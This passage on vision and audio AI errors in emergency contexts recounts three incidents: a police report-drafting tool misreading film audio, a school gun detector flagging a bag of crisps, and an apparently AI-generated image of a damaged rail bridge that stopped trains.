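News stories show how errors can reach people, but we can't calculate an error rate from them because nobody counts the cases when the same system worked. Strange or dramatic mistakes are also more likely to be reported. An invented second person on a roof might never make the news, even if it sent a boat to the wrong street. None of the three incidents below is known to involve a VLM that misdescribed a photograph.

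Police in Heber City, Utah, were testing software that drafts reports from body camera recordings when one draft stated that an officer had turned into a frog. The software had picked up the sound of *The Princess and the Frog*, a Disney film playing in the background, and treated its dialogue as part of the incident. The error came from the audio, not from a misread image, and was absurd enough that any reader would catch it, unlike a wrong street name or an extra casualty.

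In October 2025, a gun detection system at a high school in Baltimore County, Maryland, mistook a student's bag of crisps for a weapon. The system analyses security camera video and flags possible guns for people to review. School security staff checked the alert and cancelled it, but the principal didn't see the cancellation and contacted the school's police officer, who called for support. Police handcuffed the student at gunpoint. To prevent similar failures with emergency reports, dispatch software would need to send every correction to everyone who received the original report, including crews already on the road.

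In the third incident, a fake picture of serious damage to a railway bridge in Lancaster spread online after a small earthquake in north-west England in December 2025. Network Rail, which runs the tracks, stopped trains while staff inspected the bridge, delaying 32 services. The bridge was undamaged, and the picture was probably AI-generated. A VLM that described the picture accurately would still have reported a damaged bridge.
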